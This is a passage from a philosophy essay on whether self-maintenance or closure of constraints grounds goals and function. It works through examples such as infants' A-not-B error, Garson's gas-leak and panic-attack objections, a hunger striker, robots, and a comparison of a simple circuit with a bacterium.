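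Barandiaran and Rama apply this to a mistake that the psychologist Jean Piaget described in infants. An adult hides a toy at A several times, and an infant of 8 to 12 months finds it each time. The adult then hides it at B while the infant watches. After a delay of a few seconds, the infant reaches for A. More trials at A make the mistake more likely, and infants who search standing up instead of sitting do better. Barandiaran and Rama describe the mistake as a breakdown in coordination, in which reaching for A no longer serves the larger goal of finding the toy.

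This example also shows why they need the nesting. Reaching for A again strengthens the habit of reaching for A, so the movement succeeds at maintaining the habit and fails only because the infant wants the toy. We therefore have to establish that finding the toy is a goal, mainly from what the infant does next. If it keeps searching after finding nothing at A, it was probably looking for the toy.

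A planning robot could pass much the same tests by working round an obstacle, switching to another method and starting its next task after finishing the first. Barandiaran and Rama reply that a robot which merely stops when its instructions run out is indifferent to whether it succeeded, because no network of habits depends on the result. This is a good reason to deny goals to a robot with a fixed program, but a much weaker reason to deny them to one whose learned routines strengthen with use and depend on each other, even if that robot never repairs its own body. Their account may therefore attribute goals to some machines that an account based on metabolism would exclude.

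### Gas leaks and panic attacks

The philosopher Justin Garson (2017), in *Against Organizational Functions*, thinks self-maintenance is far too easy to find. He calls this the liberality objection and argues that three ways of avoiding it all fail. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, recounts two of Garson's examples. In one, gas leaks into a laboratory and knocks out any scientist who comes to seal the leak. This helps the leak persist, but knocking out scientists is surely not its function. In the other, a person's panic attacks cause nervousness and bodily changes that make further attacks more likely. The disorder maintains itself, yet it seems to be a clear case of malfunction.

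Garson's examples count against a simple version of the theory, in which anything that contributes to its own persistence has a function. They are less effective against Montévil and Mossio's definition. The hole that lets out the gas is a constraint, but the gas doesn't make or repair the hole. It only prevents someone from closing it. The example also lacks a set of constraints, each of which maintains another.

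Panic disorder is a harder case, because it does involve parts of a body that maintain one another. As Rider reconstructs their reply, defenders say that these parts belong to a larger closed system, so they don't set a standard of their own. The nervous system is supposed to detect danger for the whole person, and it fails if it raises the alarm when there is no danger. Matteo Mossio and Alvaro Moreno also distinguish closure from mere feedback. Billiard balls on a frictionless table could keep colliding forever, but their collisions would not produce or maintain the balls.

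These replies answer the examples, but they don't show that only living things are closed. Montévil and Mossio leave open whether some complex chemical systems might be closed too. If so, a network of a few reactions that maintained one another would have its own standard of success. Like the grid of XOR gates, such a system would show at most that the condition is insufficient for a goal, not that it is unnecessary.

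Rider interprets closure as a tool for building models, not as a definition of life or function, so he thinks the search for counterexamples is misguided. Following the biologist Richard Levins, he notes that a model cannot be general, realistic and precise at once, and says that the closure model gives up other virtues to gain generality. He thinks we should judge it by the research it guides. One example is a model of breast tissue by Maël Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto. They treated cells growing in a three-dimensional culture as constraining each other both directly and by reshaping the surrounding fibres, so the researchers could vary the constraints separately.

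This is a reasonable defence of closure as a part of biology, but it gives up much of what is needed to explain goals. A model can be useful without capturing what makes something the kind of thing it is, and scientists choose which processes and time scales to include in it. If closure is only a tool, a standard of success based on it could be an extrinsic description, much like Daniel Dennett's intentional stance. Rider acknowledges that the theorists who proposed closure meant to describe the causal structure of living things themselves. If they are right, they still have to answer the counterexamples.

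In 2019 Garson added that theories of function that claim not to need history tacitly rely on it. Closure involves some history, since a constraint depends on whatever made it, and Montévil and Mossio say that no description of a single moment could capture closure. At the instant Swampman was created, none of his parts would have maintained any other, but they would begin to do so almost at once. On Ruth Millikan's account, he would have no functions until something was copied because of what it did. The closure account therefore needs little history, and all of it belongs to the system itself.

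### Goals that do the system no good

Basing goals on self-maintenance also seems to exclude goals that systems plainly have. A honeybee that stings a mammal usually dies, because its barbed sting stays in the skin. If good and bad for the bee depend only on what keeps it alive, stinging a mammal is a mistake. Garson's summary of the organisational approach includes a common extension that also counts contributions to reproduction. This covers a salmon that dies after spawning, but most worker bees don't reproduce. Defenders of the approach could say that the colony maintains itself and that the sting serves the colony, just as a skin cell's work serves the animal. The goal would then belong to the colony.

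That answer doesn't help with a hunger striker, who may have no children and may die for people she has never met. Barandiaran and Rama could say that eating would betray the convictions that make up her identity. Their account does explain why someone might damage her body to preserve a way of life, and it may also explain smoking, a habit that sustains itself at the body's expense. But if the hunger striker dies, her habits and convictions end too. Judged by self-maintenance, she would fail by holding out until death and succeed by giving up, which seems the wrong way round.

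The best reply is probably to separate the capacity for goals from what each goal is about. Perhaps only self-maintaining systems can have goals, though those goals need not serve self-maintenance. On this view, a hunger striker can have goals because she is alive, even if pursuing one of them kills her. This is plausible, but survival is then no longer the standard for whether a particular action succeeds. Something else has to explain why her goal is the release of a prisoner, and self-maintenance was meant to explain facts of that kind.

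Artefacts raise the opposite problem from the gas leak. Montévil and Mossio observe that the parts of a computer don't disintegrate when someone takes it apart, whereas the parts of an organism soon do. So on their kind of account, a chess program has no goals of its own, and neither does a robot vacuum cleaner that returns to its charger when its battery is low. The robot maintains its energy supply but not its wheels, sensors or circuits. Many people will accept this result, but it is harder to accept for two robots with the same control system, one of which also has a workshop where it replaces its worn parts. Both clean floors in the same way and respond to dirt for the same reasons. It is hard to believe that only the robot with the workshop has a goal of cleaning floors, although it may well be the only one with a goal of surviving.

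### A circuit and a bacterium

The two kinds of account give nearly opposite results for two simple systems: the circuit in which A and B each copy the other correctly nine times in ten, and a bacterium that swims towards food. The bacterium can't sense direction at a single moment, so it compares the current concentration of a chemical with the concentration a little earlier. A pathway of molecules carries the result from receptors in its membrane to the flagellum that moves it.

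| | Circuit | Bacterium |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated information | about 0.30 ibits under the 2025 revision | nobody has calculated it |
| Border according to integration | around A and B | unknown, and might leave out the membrane |
| Closure of constraints | none | yes |
| Border according to closure | none | includes the membrane |
| Possible failure by its own standard | none | running out of food, among others |

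The circuit is a unified system, but it can't fail at anything. When A copies B wrongly, an engineer may call it an error, but the circuit's wires and switches will last just as long as when A copies B correctly, so neither outcome helps or harms the circuit.

Potter and Mitchell present the bacterium as integrated too. The pathway's response to a given chemical depends on the cell's metabolic state, and the cell also responds to temperature, acidity and other conditions. They conclude that the pathway alone can't be the cause of the swimming. But a part can respond to its context without forming a complex with it, which would require influence in both directions. Metabolism affects the pathway inside the cell, while the pathway affects metabolism partly through the surroundings, by moving the cell to more food. The thermostat's main loop also ran through its surroundings, the room. Other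 loops may well unify the bacterium, but its skill in finding food doesn't prove that they do.

The standard of success is easier to find. Suppose the bacterium's food receptor responds to a chemical that the cell can't digest. Every transition in the pathway from receptor to flagellum happens just as it would for real food. Swimming towards the chemical is still a mistake, because the cell needs material to rebuild its enzymes and membrane and can't get any from it.

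Two genes in the bacterium could also form a circuit with the same transition table as A and B, and control whether the cell makes an enzyme for digesting a certain sugar. The pair could then be in the wrong state, for example if it switched the enzyme off when that sugar was the only food available. The genes would still constrain each other just as A and B do, so the standard would come from the cell, which builds the circuit and needs the enzyme.
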